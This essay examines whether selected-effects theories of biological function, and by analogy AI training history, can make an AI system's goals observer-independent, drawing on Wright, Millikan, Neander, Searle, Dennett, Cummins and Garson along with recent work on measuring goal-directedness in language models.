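# Selected-effects theories of function and whether training history can fix an AI system's goals

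## What would make a goal depend on the observer?

Selected-effects theories, which philosophers of biology have debated since the 1970s, hold that a trait's function is the effect for which past selection favoured it. The debate has mostly concerned organs and animal behaviour. On these theories, hearts are for pumping blood whether or not anybody describes them that way. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it repeatedly until it does well at some task, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and this process looks at least superficially like selection. If selection can give a heart a function, perhaps training can give an AI system a goal, and perhaps that goal would be a fact about the system and not only a convenient way for people to describe it.

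People tend to confuse two questions: whether a system's history fixes what it is supposed to do, and whether that history helps predict what it will do. A heart is supposed to pump blood even during a heart attack, but knowing this doesn't help predict whether it will.

### Functions, goals and mere effects

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Both effects are regular, but only pumping seems to be what the heart is for. A heart that pumped silently would just be unusual, while one that thumped without moving any blood would be defective. "Function" here means what a part or trait is for, as opposed to something it merely happens to do.

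A goal is an outcome against which the behaviour of a whole system counts as success or failure. In *Teleology*, Tugby (2024) uses examples to distinguish goals from functions. A coat peg has a function but is too simple to pursue a goal. A thermostat has the goal of holding a room at a certain temperature, and the metal strip inside it has the function of gauging that temperature. Tugby thinks a part gets its function by contributing to some system's goal. But a whole animal can have a goal without having a function in anything larger.

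A ball in a basin rolls to the bottom from any side and returns there if nudged. This is a problem for a mid-twentieth-century group of theorists who, inspired by self-correcting machines, tried to define goal-directed systems as those that reach the same end from different starting points and make up for disturbances on the way. The philosopher Ernest Nagel answered that goal-directed systems differ from the ball in their internal organisation. As Lee and McShea explain in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Nagel counts a homing torpedo as goal-directed because a movement of the target ship sets off a chain of coordinated changes among the torpedo's parts, which ends in the rudder turning. The ball has no such internal process. Tugby also mentions the less comfortable option of accepting that the ball is goal-directed to a very low degree.

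In a passage quoted in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel recalls that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. He leaves open whether today's distinction between goal-directed processes and others has an objective basis or depends on the perspective of whoever draws it.

### What "observer-relative" means

The term "observer-relative" comes from John Searle. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he calls a feature observer-relative if it exists only relative to the attitudes of people who observe or use the thing. An object on the table has a certain mass and chemical make-up no matter what anyone thinks, but it is a screwdriver only because people made it to be one, use it as one or regard it as one. People can still be wrong about observer-relative features. Someone who denies that the object is a screwdriver is mistaken,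 just as someone can be mistaken about whether a piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill.

A fact is observer-relative only if it would change or vanish if people described or regarded the thing differently while everything else about it stayed the same. A mind can cause a fact without making it observer-relative. Engineers dig a canal, but its depth doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. Tugby makes this point about homing missiles, which somebody has to program and launch, but whose goal-directedness could still be a feature of the missile itself. A fact can also be hard to discover without being observer-relative. Biologists were still working out what the thymus does in the 1960s, but the answer didn't depend on their opinions.

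Searle's quick test is whether the feature could exist if there had never been any sentient beings. The test is too broad, because the canal's depth fails it even though the depth is not observer-relative. Without people there would be no canal. Searle calls the test rough-and-ready, and in *Social Ontology* (2006) he says only that a fact that fails it is a candidate for being observer-relative. His "observers and users" also include makers and designers, so "observer-relative" covers both an object's origin in somebody's plans and its dependence on somebody's present point of view. This ambiguity hardly matters for hearts, but it matters a good deal for AI systems because people build them on purpose.

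### Searle on assigned functions

Searle claims that all functions are observer-relative, including biological ones. He accepts that hearts pump blood and that circulation helps keep organisms alive, and that these causal facts don't depend on us. But calling pumping the heart's function also implies that there can be malfunction, disease, and better and worse hearts. We don't call stones better or worse until someone gives them a use, such as holding down paper. Searle argues that we judge hearts this way because we value survival. If we thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God with thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and the noisiest heart would be the best. If we valued death above all, cancer would have a function.

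He turns this into a dilemma for anyone who wants functions that don't depend on observers. If "function" is defined by causes alone, the definition describes only more causes and nothing functional, but if it is defined by the furtherance of life or health, the definition includes our values.

Searle knew of Larry Wright's and Ruth Millikan's historical definitions of function and objected to them. He thinks his heart would still have the function of pumping even if the Darwinian story about hearts turned out to be false. Colds exist because they spread germs, so a historical definition seems to give colds the function of spreading germs, which sounds wrong. He also thinks no history can explain why something with a function is "supposed to" do what it does. Finally, he notes that oars are for rowing, and that rowing is simply pushing against water with a lever that turns on a fixed point,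 yet it sounds false to say that oars are for pushing against water in this way. Redescribing the same activity should make no difference to a plain causal fact, so he takes this as a clue that a mind is involved.

The thumping example shows only that people with other values would care about a different effect of the heart. Whether the heart would then *be for* thumping is still in dispute, and an opponent can reply that the worshippers had merely found a use for the noise. *Screwdriver Philosophy* (Kroes, 2003) makes a similar point with a coin. People can and do use coins to turn screws, but a coin is not a screwdriver, as Searle himself grants in a footnote. Searle's account has trouble explaining why, because both objects are physically suited to turning screws and are used for it. One could appeal to the designers' intentions, but Kroes asks why designers should outrank users.

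The objection about "supposed to" is harder to dismiss. Searle later put it in its simplest form when he described functions as causes that serve a purpose and asked where the purposes come from. Anyone who thinks that history can replace the observer needs to answer that question.

### Dennett on goals as good predictions

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The first is to work from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The second, which is often easier, is to assume that it will work as designed. This is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third, which is sometimes the practical choice, is the intentional stance: treat the thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it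 will act on them. Dennett holds that if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further question about whether it has them deep down. On this view, a system has a goal if treating it as having that goal predicts its behaviour well.

One objection to Dennett's intentional stance is that it would let anything count as having goals. We could say, for example, that a lectern wants to stay where it is. Dennett replies that this description doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do, because we already knew it would not move and chose the desire to fit.

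Dennett argues that people would still have beliefs and desires even if some observers could predict their behavior without taking the stance. He imagines Martians so good at physics that they can predict the stock market particle by particle. There are countless ways of moving one's fingers and vocal cords to order 500 shares of General Motors, and the market responds to all of them alike. Martians who saw only the particles would miss this real pattern. Observers can choose whether to take up the stance, but whether it succeeds is, in his words, "perfectly objective". He explicitly discourages the reading on which beliefs and desires exist only from some observer's point of view, although people still cite him for something close to it.

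Dennett does concede that two rival interpretations of the same system may be about equally good, and better than any others, and that nothing more then settles which is right. A simple thermostat may "believe" that the room is too cold, but the same device connected to a water tank would have a belief about the water level instead. Dennett thinks that richer senses and more varied behaviour reduce this ambiguity until, for human beings, it is negligible in practice, though never zero in principle.

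A further problem with chatbots is that people adopt the intentional stance without checking whether it predicts anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such attributions can come from the observer's habits of interpretation rather than from any capacity of the system. By Dennett's criterion, an urge to attribute a goal to a system is not evidence that the system has it.

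### What people train when they train an AI system

A neural network is a large mathematical function. It takes in numbers that represent, say, a piece of text, and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each possible next word. Its weights are adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine which output each input produces. The loss is a number that measures how badly the outputs do on the training task. The usual way to reduce it is gradient descent, in which a program calculates for each weight whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, moves every weight a small step in that direction, and repeats this many times.

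In supervised learning, the training data contain the right answers, and the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from them. Reinforcement learning doesn't require a list of right answers. The system tries things and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for what it does. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to write a goal into the weights in either case, and a person who reads them will find only numbers.

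### Can anyone measure a goal?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. Their running example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. To ask how far the mouse is "after" the cheese, they consider how a cheese-seeker would behave at every level of competence, assuming at each level the most random behaviour that still gets the cheese that often. They pick the version that best predicts the actual mouse and compare its predictions with a coin toss. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the sum is

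0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero.

A mouse that runs *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 on this measure. MacDermott and colleagues note this and mention that a minus sign would mark the difference. They also acknowledge that the score is "highly dependent on which variables we choose" to measure. Any system that acts without randomness gets the maximum score if the candidate goal is to perform exactly the actions it performs, so measuring how far a language model aims at the text it outputs would tell us little.

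Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score shows how well a system fits the model the researcher applies to it, rather than any underlying property of the system. They give several reasons, of quite different kinds.

It can be unclear how specific a system's goal is. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. It might or might not settle for cream cheese, or for cheese that it can only eat tomorrow. One can always make a goal more specific by adding a condition, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell whether a system has the original goal or the more specific one.

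Other cases involve goals that are out of reach. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a way of seeking it as any other. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, a mouse that wants to collect black holes looks just like one that does not. MacDermott and colleagues proved that their score is zero whenever a system cannot affect the outcome, which resolves some of these cases. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that measuring a system's abilities separately could help with the rest.

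A further reason is that when two mice are in the maze and each one's best move depends on what the other does, the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Looking inside the system does not help either, they say, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal and because a goal may lie partly outside the head. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow. In an experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained a separate classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

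The two mice are a case of a fact being hard to discover, which is different from a fact that depends on the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves remark that a failure to measure something does not show it to be absent. The same applies to the experiment, in which two types of classifier could not read a task off raw weights. Other methods have done better. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model steer through grid mazes to a goal square. From its activations, the numbers a network computes while it works on an input, they could decode a coarse map that included the positions of the model and the goal.

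The problem of grain is the serious one, and the mazes of Arghal and colleagues illustrate it. When they left a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Its goal may have been to reach the square, or to reach the square and pick up keys when they are handy, or the key may just have distracted it. More experiments would narrow the candidates, as they would for the mouse and the cream cheese, but might never leave exactly one. This problem is different from observer-relativity. If nothing about the mouse decides between "cheese" and "food", then nothing decides it for any observer. The observer matters only when somebody picks one anyway and reports it as the mouse's goal.

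Rajcic and Søgaard take a milder position than their title suggests. They accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind them. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations of many interacting agents.

### Three tests

An account that grounds a system's goal in something other than an observer's say-so would have to pass three tests.

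1. The world has to settle the goal. If people changed only their descriptions of the system, and the system and its past stayed as they are, the goal would have to stay the same too.
2. The goal has to be determinate enough that the grounding picks out one, say "cheese", over its close rivals "food" and "something yellow".
3. There has to be room for failure. A system must be able to have a goal and miss it, perhaps every time, or else "goal" is just another word for whatever the system does.

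Tugby asks for something similar from theories of function. True claims about functions need something in the world that makes them true, and a theory must be able to tell a thing that malfunctions from a thing that has no function. Searle's assigned functions handle failure very well. A safety valve so badly made that it never prevents an explosion still has the function of preventing explosions, because people gave it that job. Assigned functions fail the first test by design. Dennett's patterns have a good claim to pass the first test, but he openly declines to guarantee that they pass the second. They have trouble with the third, since a system that nearly always misses its goal gives a predictor little reason to attribute that goal to it. The mouse that keeps running from the cheese might be very bad at getting cheese or good at avoiding it, and its moves look the same either way. Its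 ancestry might distinguish the two cases, because failure doesn't change ancestry, and a heart that has stopped beating still descends from hearts that pumped.

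## How does the selected-effects theory say what a trait is for?

Selected-effects theories are attempts to turn this point about ancestry into a definition of function. Philosophers developed the definition in stages, mostly by noticing what earlier versions had wrongly counted as functions.

Most versions of the theory go back to a formula that Larry Wright published in 1973. On Wright's account, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a consequence of X's being there. For example, animals have hearts because hearts pump, and the pumping happens because the hearts are there, so pumping is the heart's function. Thumping is also a consequence of having a heart, but it isn't why animals have hearts, so it isn't the heart's function.

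Wright included the clause about consequences, which can look redundant, to handle cases like oxygen in the blood. Oxygen is there because it binds to haemoglobin, the protein that carries it. But binding isn't its function, because binding is how the oxygen comes to be there rather than a result of its being there. Its function is to release energy, which does result from its being there.

The formula is very general. Tugby points out that it even seems to fit chairs, since people keep making a certain kind of chair because it is comfortable.

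### The leaking hose

Wright's two conditions also hold for some things that aren't for anything. Christopher Boorse gave an example in 1976. A laboratory hose carrying chlorine gas splits, and a scientist who goes to mend it breathes the gas and passes out. The split is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have repaired it, and the release of gas is a consequence of the split. Wright's conditions therefore imply that releasing gas is the split's function, even though the split is just damage.

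The heart and the split each have an effect that helps keep them in existence, but hearts also have a history of competition. Ancestral animals varied in how well their hearts pumped, and those with better hearts left more offspring, which inherited the better hearts. The split did not compete with other splits that released less gas, and it left no descendants. If a function requires selection among variants, the heart still has a function but the split does not, although Wright's formula implies that it does.

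*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) raises a separate objection to Wright's use of "because". Wright thought an organ could be there because it is true *now* that such organs have a certain effect, and he denied that "because hearts pump" is short for "because hearts pumped in the past". Millikan objects that he never explained how something being true now could cause something else to be true now, and her own theory relies entirely on the past.

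### Ancestors and copies

Millikan's term for a function that an item has because of its history, whether or not the item can now perform it, is "proper function". In rough outline, an item has F as a proper function if it meets either of these conditions:

1. The item is a copy of earlier items, or a copy of a copy. Those earlier items actually did F, partly thanks to the properties that the item shares with them through copying, and the item exists because they did F.
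2. Something else produced the item. That producer had F as a proper function of its own, and it normally achieves F by producing items like this one.

An item has a derived function when it gets that function from whatever produced it. For example, a chameleon's skin may match an unfamiliar background by taking on a pattern that no chameleon has had before. The mechanism that produced the pattern exists because it hid earlier chameleons, so the new pattern is also for hiding.

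Karen Neander gave the other standard version. According to Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, the proper function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes her full definition for the parts of organisms. An item's function is to do whatever items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors, and that caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the item. (Inclusive fitness counts an animal's own offspring together with the extra offspring that it helps its relatives to have. The genotype is the relevant set of genes.)

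If the item is a patient's heart, the organism is the patient, and the "items of its type" are the hearts of the patient's ancestors, going back long before there were people. Those hearts pumped blood, thumped, took up room in the chest and added weight. Pumping contributed to the ancestors' fitness, while the extra weight, if anything, reduced it. The contribution must also have caused selection of the genotype. The patient's heart is for pumping because pumping meets this condition too. Some ancestors carried gene variants that built slightly better pumps, they left more descendants for that reason, and the variants spread.

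The theory needs the final clause about selection even though the clause about fitness already excludes the weight. Cummins (1975) points out in *Functional Analysis* that heart sounds help people survive, because doctors use them in diagnosis. Thumping has therefore contributed a little to the survival of some recent ancestors. But this benefit hasn't caused any gene for louder hearts to spread, so thumping still isn't a function.

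The definition depends on which effect caused hearts to spread. Thumping spread along with pumping because the same hearts did both, but a heart that pumped silently would have spread just as well. It's less clear whether history can separate "pumping blood" from "delivering oxygen" in the same way, and much of the later debate is about such cases.

Millikan's definition gives the same result for the heart but needs an extra step, because hearts are not copied directly from other hearts. Parents pass on copies of their genes, and the genes build a new heart each time. So for Millikan, an organ's function is roughly what ancestral organs did that helped the genes responsible for them proliferate.

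The two definitions differ in scope. Neander's mentions a genotype, so it covers only what organisms inherit through their genes. Millikan intends hers to cover words, customs, tools and learned behaviour as well. An artificial neural network has no genotype, so anyone looking for functions in one has to start from a definition closer to Millikan's.

Millikan's rough conditions also don't mention competition. An item could exist because its ancestors did F, even if those ancestors never had rivals. In *Etiological Theories of Function*, Buller argues that philosophers have conflated two theories, a strong one and a weak one, which give selection different roles in defining function. ("Etiological" theories define function by an item's causal history.) Buller prefers the weak theory, which requires only that the trait helped ancestors survive and reproduce, and so pass it on. Boorse's hose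 doesn't decide between them, because the split isn't a copy of anything and so has no function on either theory.

When every member of a species has had a trait for a long time, there may be no alternatives for selection to favour it over. In practice, harmful mutations keep appearing and selection keeps removing them, which is enough for the trait to keep its function. For occasional periods with no variation at all, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Peter Schwartz's suggestion that the trait keeps its function as long as it remains useful.

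Millikan and Neander also disagreed about what kind of definition they were offering. William Harvey described the function of the heart in the seventeenth century and can't have meant anything about natural selection. Several critics, including Wright and Boorse, used this as an objection to evolutionary definitions. Millikan answered that her definition was theoretical, like "water is H2O", and that people talked about water for centuries without knowing what it was. Neander thought this conceded too much and defended the theory as an analysis of what "function" means in biology.

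Millikan's answer also bears on Searle's objection that his heart would still be for pumping even if the Darwinian account of hearts turned out to be false. People would certainly still say that it was, but on Millikan's view they would be mistaken, like people who call fool's gold gold, unless some other history of copying gave hearts the same function. Critics have found this hard to accept, especially when they imagine a perfect duplicate of a person, but one that has no history.

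### Why zebras have stripes

Garson's *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter* begins with the question of why zebras have stripes, which biologists have argued over since Darwin's time. Darwin doubted that stripes could hide a zebra on an open plain. Other biologists have proposed that the stripes cool the animal or draw zebras together into herds. In 2014 Tim Caro and colleagues argued that the stripes deter biting flies. Tsetse flies, which carry the parasite that causes sleeping sickness, avoid striped surfaces. The question is still controversial, but suppose Caro is right.

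Stripes also regularly entertain safari guests, which may even bring in money for conservation. But zebras didn't come to have stripes because striped ones pleased more tourists. On the selected-effects theory, the entertainment is therefore an accident, while deterring flies is the function.

When biologists say that stripes are for deterring flies, they usually also mean to explain why zebras have them. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) describes how an effect of stripes can help explain why they exist. Stripes on earlier zebras deterred flies, so those zebras left more offspring than plain ones, and this is part of the reason zebras have stripes today. The explanation isn't circular, because it explains today's stripes by the effects of earlier ones.

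Cummins thinks that selection explains less than this. Whether an organism grows a certain structure depends on the genetic plan it inherits. Mutations change these plans whether or not the change is useful, while selection only removes organisms with bad plans and doesn't change the plans themselves. Cummins's example is the contractile vacuole, which removes excess water from single-celled organisms living in fresh water. Some marine species also have one, although they have the opposite problem, and Cummins thinks its presence almost certainly has the same explanation in both groups.

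Cummins is right about individuals. A particular foal has stripes because it inherited the genes for them, not because stripes deter flies. But Garson is explaining why a population contains any striped zebras now, however common or rare they are. Selection may even keep a trait rare, as with the roughly 1% of male ruffs, a kind of bird, that look like females. Cummins allows that selection might explain why organisms with contractile vacuoles still occur at all, which is all the selected-effects theory needs. The vacuoles of the marine species may have lost their old function or acquired another.

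A trait's function also depends on whose trait it is. Searle objected that a historical definition would give colds the function of spreading germs. If selection among viruses favoured the ones that made people sneeze, then something in the virus has the function of provoking sneezes, but nothing in the sneezing person does. In a similar case that Garson describes, the coat proteins of the sleeping-sickness parasite have the function of helping it evade the host's immune system, which is very bad for the host.

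### How a heart can fail

A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. According to Garson, this is because the function depends entirely on the heart's history, while its ability to perform the function depends on its present condition. Disease changes that condition without changing the heart's ancestry.

A trait may even fail most of the time to do what it is for. Millikan points out that the typical mating display may attract no mate, and the typical distraction display may not distract the predator. Each display can still be for the effect it occasionally had in the past. So someone who knows what a display is for knows what would count as success, but may not know how often to expect it.

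Searle asked where the "supposed to" comes from if nobody supplies a purpose. Selected-effects theorists mostly answer that they need a weaker sense of "supposed to" than he thinks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when they call functions "normative", they generally mean only that a thing can have a function without performing it, not that anybody ought to do anything about it. On this view, a heart attack is bad because people want to live, but it counts as a malfunction because of how hearts came to exist.

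This account of malfunction contains only more causes, as Searle could object, but those causes are enough to distinguish a failing heart from a merely unusual one, whatever anyone values. If Searle's worshippers cared only about thumping, their hearts would still be for pumping. The theory therefore passes the first and third tests of the previous section, at least as they apply to functions, because people's descriptions don't settle what a trait is for and a trait can fail to do what it is for.

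### What Cummins means by "function"

Cummins thinks that functions explain how a larger system manages to do something, not why a thing is there. An assembly line can make a product because each worker can do some simpler task and the workers do these tasks in the right order. A worker may have other abilities, such as singing, but the worker's function on the line is whatever they do that helps explain the output. If the line makes several products, the same worker may have a different function for each.

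A part has the causal-role function of doing F, relative to an explanation of how the whole system can do G, if the part can do F and the explanation succeeds partly by mentioning that ability. When biologists explain how the body moves food and oxygen around, they mention that the heart can pump, so relative to that explanation the heart's function is to pump.

A part's function changes with the choice of G. Cummins gives an example in which the whole circulatory system makes a throbbing noise, and the heart's beating explains why the noise can speed up and slow down. The explanation is true, but Cummins doesn't want to conclude that the heart is for making noise, because the explanation is trivial and only accounts for a noise by smaller noises. Talk of functions is worthwhile when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the system's and different in type, and when the parts need a complicated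 organisation to produce the system's ability.

Cummins admits that this is a matter of degree and that some will find it philosophically disappointing. He also grants that, relative to some explanation, producing a throb may really be the heart's function. On his account, someone explaining how a parent's heartbeat soothes a baby could correctly say that the heart's function is to throb.

Once an investigator has chosen G, it's a matter of fact whether the heart's pumping or thumping helps to explain it. But a heart contributes to many capacities, and on this account nothing about the heart or its past makes one of them the right choice of G. What counts as *the* function of the heart therefore depends on the observer. Two investigators could agree on every fact about a heart, including its evolution, and still correctly give it different functions because they wanted to explain different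 things.

Cummins's account also counts some odd things as functions. Tugby repeats an example from John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter, who say that no meteorologist would call producing rainbows a function of mist. Millikan uses the example of clouds, which function as rain producers in the water cycle but have no purpose. She concludes that Cummins has described what it is to *function as* something. A rock can function as a paperweight even though that isn't what the rock is for.

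The two accounts differ most on malfunction. By Cummins's definition, a part must be able to do F for F to be its function, so a heart that can no longer pump no longer has that function. Cummins notes that people say a safety device is for preventing accidents even when it can't. He attributes this to the intentions of designers and users, which he sets aside because scientists studying brains or organisms have no use for them.

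Biologists do ask how things work without asking how they evolved, which supports Cummins's account. He imagines that flying no longer helps pigeons to maintain their species, perhaps because they have no predators and plenty of food. We would still say that the function of their wings is to enable them to fly, and an anatomist would still explain flight by analysing the wing's parts. A selected-effects theorist can agree as long as past selection for flight still counts towards the wings' function, but if that selection had stopped long ago, the selected-effects theory and Cummins's account would give different answers.

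Many selected-effects theorists accept that biologists use "function" for both selected effects and causal roles. Researchers who study which components of a neural network produce some ability are also looking for causal roles. They can find these roles without knowing anything about how training produced the network, but they can't learn from the roles alone which of the network's abilities it is *supposed* to have.

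### Does a broken heart still belong to the type?

Around 2000 Paul Sheldon Davies argued that the selected-effects theory doesn't allow for malfunction either. Selection favours things that have a certain property over things that lack it, so Davies reasoned that the selected type includes only things with the property, such as hearts that can pump. A heart that can't pump doesn't belong to that type and doesn't have its function, so it can't malfunction. Davies accepted this conclusion and argued that biology can do without a naturalistic notion of malfunction.

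The argument depends on sorting hearts into types by what they can do now, and Millikan had already rejected that way of sorting. A piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being one. A can opener built on a new principle may be unlike every earlier can opener and fail to open any cans, yet still be a can opener. Resemblance to working examples is therefore neither enough nor necessary to make something a member of a type. A diseased heart counts as a heart because it grew from copies of the genes that built earlier hearts, through the same kind of process, even if something went wrong on the way.

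Ancestry alone, however, would group too many traits under one type. A penguin's flipper descends from the wings of birds that flew, but nobody thinks it is a defective wing. Theorists who rely on descent therefore have to say where one type ends and the next begins. Garson and Papineau's *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* cites Neander and Alex Rosenberg's proposal to divide a lineage wherever the selection pressures on it change. Selection stopped favouring flight in the penguin's ancestors and began to favour swimming, so flippers count as a new type.

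This does make an item's type depend on selection again, as Davies wanted, but the selection acted on the item's ancestors. Whether this particular heart works is irrelevant, so a heart that has failed still belongs to the type. Even so, if development goes so badly wrong that only a lump of tissue forms where the heart should be, there may be no answer to whether the lump is a defective heart. Millikan accepts such borderline cases and says they come from a partial failure of whatever produced the item, never from the item's own failure to perform.

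### Selection without copying

In the theories described so far, something can have a function of its own, as opposed to a derived one, only if it belongs to a line of copies. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, thinks this restriction is arbitrary. On his theory, a trait gets its function from whatever it did that led it to reproduce more than its rivals within a population, or to outlast them. He calls outlasting rivals "differential retention". Zebra stripes get their function from reproduction, because striped zebras left more offspring. Garson added retention mainly because of synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals to other cells.

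Synapses compete with one another even though they don't reproduce. In experiments published in 1963, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel raised kittens with one eye covered. Most cells in a kitten's visual cortex normally respond to both eyes. After a few months, most of these kittens' cells responded only to the eye that had stayed open, even after the other was uncovered. Disuse alone can't explain this, because the cells still responded to both eyes in kittens deprived of sight in both. Apparently the active synapses had displaced the inactive ones. Garson argues that the surviving synapses thereby acquired the new function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain.

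Garson and Papineau illustrate the idea with two synapses. A rat is in a new place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons responds to red and another to blue, and each has a synapse onto a third neuron that makes the rat eat. The rat gets food when it bites a red thing and nothing when it bites a blue one, so its brain keeps the first synapse and eliminates the second. The surviving synapse now has the function of making the rat eat, because that effect led the brain to keep it.

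Garson and Papineau find it far-fetched to call this copying just because a successful synapse may help its neuron to grow more synapses. If a woman's first child gives her so much joy that she decides to have another, the second child is not a copy of the first. There is also no reason to expect the later synapses to resemble the winning synapse more than the losing one.

Millikan has another way to give these synapses functions. The brain's general capacity for selecting synapses evolved because it helped animals adapt to their surroundings, so the arrangements it produces can have the derived function of helping them adapt too. Garson accepts that derived functions exist but thinks they aren't needed here. He argues that the traditional theory is worth accepting because it separates functions from accidents, explains why a trait is there and allows for malfunction. Selection among synapses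 provides a basis for all three without copying, so anyone persuaded by those reasons should accept the generalized theory too.

The argument doesn't work against someone who accepts the traditional theory on other grounds, for instance because biologists who call a trait functional sometimes just mean that it evolved by natural selection. Garson concedes this, but replies that the theory's main defenders have not usually argued for it that way, and that it's doubtful whether biologists do mean that.

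Not every lasting change in a brain counts as retention. Under Hebb's rule, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when one often activates the other. Garson doesn't think this strengthening creates a new function by itself, because nothing has been retained over anything else. He does count trial-and-error learning, because one behaviour is retained over the others the animal tried.

Even so, the theory may include too much. Hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones, but nobody thinks that hardness is for resisting the waves. Garson's definition therefore includes the words "within a population". Members of a population affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing, whereas scattered rocks erode independently. Neander gave him a harder case, in which the rocks lie in a pile and the hard ones grind down the soft ones as the waves move them. Boorse's laboratory could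 raise the same problem if it had several leaking hoses, because a leak that knocks out the scientist keeps the other leaks from being mended. Garson now thinks his early account of populations created its own problems, and he revised it in 2024.

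## Does what was selected for depend on how we describe the history?

On the selected-effects theory, a trait's function depends on what happened to its ancestors, so nobody's present opinion should affect it. But anyone describing that history has to specify which effect selection favoured, which individuals were competing and which period counts. If any of these depends on that person's interests, so does the function.

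Some vagueness about what was selected for would be harmless to the theory. The word "bald" is vague, because for a few men there is no right answer about whether they are bald, but this doesn't make baldness depend on who is looking. Observer-relativity would be much worse, because functions would then vary with people's interests, as Cummins's causal roles do.

### The frog and the fly

The standard example is the leopard frog. When a small dark thing moves across its field of view, the frog shoots out its tongue. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, explains that the frog's eyesight is too poor to tell a fly from a pellet. Where its ancestors lived, however, small dark moving things were usually flies, and flies are food. (Real frogs eat other things as well, but philosophers usually ignore this.)

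A detector in the frog responds to the target and triggers the tongue. The detector could be for finding flies, food or just small dark moving things, and what counts as a mistake depends on which of these it is for. A frog that swallows an inedible pellet has made a mistake if the detector is for finding food, but not if it is for finding small dark moving things.

In 1990, the philosopher Jerry Fodor supposed that flies are the only small dark moving things in the frog's pond. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful to the frog as snapping at small dark moving things, so Fodor concluded that we can describe the detector's function either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if a function depends on how we choose to describe it, it can't be used to explain minds in terms of natural facts.

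### Sober's sieve

In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), Elliott Sober describes a toy that helps with part of this. It contains large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones. It also has several disks, with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. When someone shakes the toy, only the small green balls reach the bottom.

Sober says there has been selection *of* green balls, because the balls at the bottom are green. But there has been selection *for* smallness and not for greenness, because a ball gets through the holes because of its size. In the same way, there is selection for a trait in a population if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. When hearts spread, there was selection of thumping and of pumping, but selection only for pumping.

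This settles the cases in which one property causes the selection and another merely accompanies the first. "The toy sorts for green" is false even if the person saying it cares only about colour.

It doesn't settle whether Sober's toy selects for being small or for being big. Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini point out that people who sieve flour want the smallest bits, while people who pan for gold want the largest. Sober agrees, and says he stipulated that "the name of the game" was to reach the bottom. He thinks natural selection needs no stipulation, because there is selection for traits that help organisms survive and reproduce, not for traits that do the opposite. This seems right for frogs, since dying out doesn't count as success in the way that leaving descendants does.

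The frog's case also differs from the toy because, unlike the balls' colour, each of the likely candidates made a causal difference. The target's darkness helped to set off the tongue, and its nutrients helped to keep the frog alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case, due to Neander, in which antelopes evolve a new form of haemoglobin that takes up more oxygen. This lets them move to higher ground, where they find richer pasture, become healthier and have more young. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for all of these effects, because each led to the next. The problem of choosing among such effects would remain even if dark specks and food had often occurred separately in the frog's pond.

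Many philosophers have tried to get a single answer by asking what would have happened if the properties had not occurred together. Artiga sets out their reasoning. If dark specks had been pellets, frogs would not have evolved to snap at them, and if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to snap at red triangles. These philosophers conclude that the detector is for flies.

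But the same reasoning also applies to flies. If flies had not been nutritious, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that was, so the detector must be for food. Usher (2004) remarks in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* that being a fly is then just as accidental as being a dark speck. Goode and Griffiths took this reasoning to its conclusion. Food matters only because it enhances fitness, so the frog's detector, and every other detector in nature, would be for detecting "fitness-enhancing things". Artiga thinks both sides have misapplied Sober's distinction, but he accepts that this conclusion is absurd.

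### The tongue's needs and the eye's abilities

Millikan and Neander both try to find a stopping point. Each defends a version of teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain what a mental state represents by its function, but they start from different ends of the mechanism.

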